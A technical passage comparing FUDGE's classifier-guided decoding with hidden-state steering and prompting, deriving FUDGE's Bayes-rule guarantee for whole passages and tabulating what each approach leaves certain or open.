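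For a whole passage, FUDGE has a guarantee that no edit of the hidden state discussed here can match. By Bayes' rule, each step multiplies the model's probability by P(a | x₁ … x_t) / P(a | x₁ … x_{t−1}). Over the passage, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving

P(passage | a) = P(passage) P(a | passage) / P(a).

If the classifier is exactly right about the texts the model would write, FUDGE produces each passage as often as it would appear among the unedited model's texts that have the property. Real classifiers make errors, which can build up over the steps. Yang and Klein apply theirs only to the 200 most likely tokens at each step, so FUDGE can't pick a token that the model ranks lower.

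The other approaches guarantee less about the passage:

| Approach | What is certain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector added to the final hidden state | the shift in the log odds of any two words at each step | whether the passage expresses the concept and makes sense |
| Edit at an earlier layer | the edited coordinates at that layer | how later layers and later positions respond |
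| Prompting | the weights are unchanged and the hidden states come from a real text | whether the model follows the instruction |

FUDGE's classifier has to assess many candidate words at every step, whereas adding a vector takes almost no computation. FUDGE also leaves the model's own computations unchanged, so its success doesn't show whether the model uses a particular direction for number. Many of the edits to hidden states were originally made to find that out.
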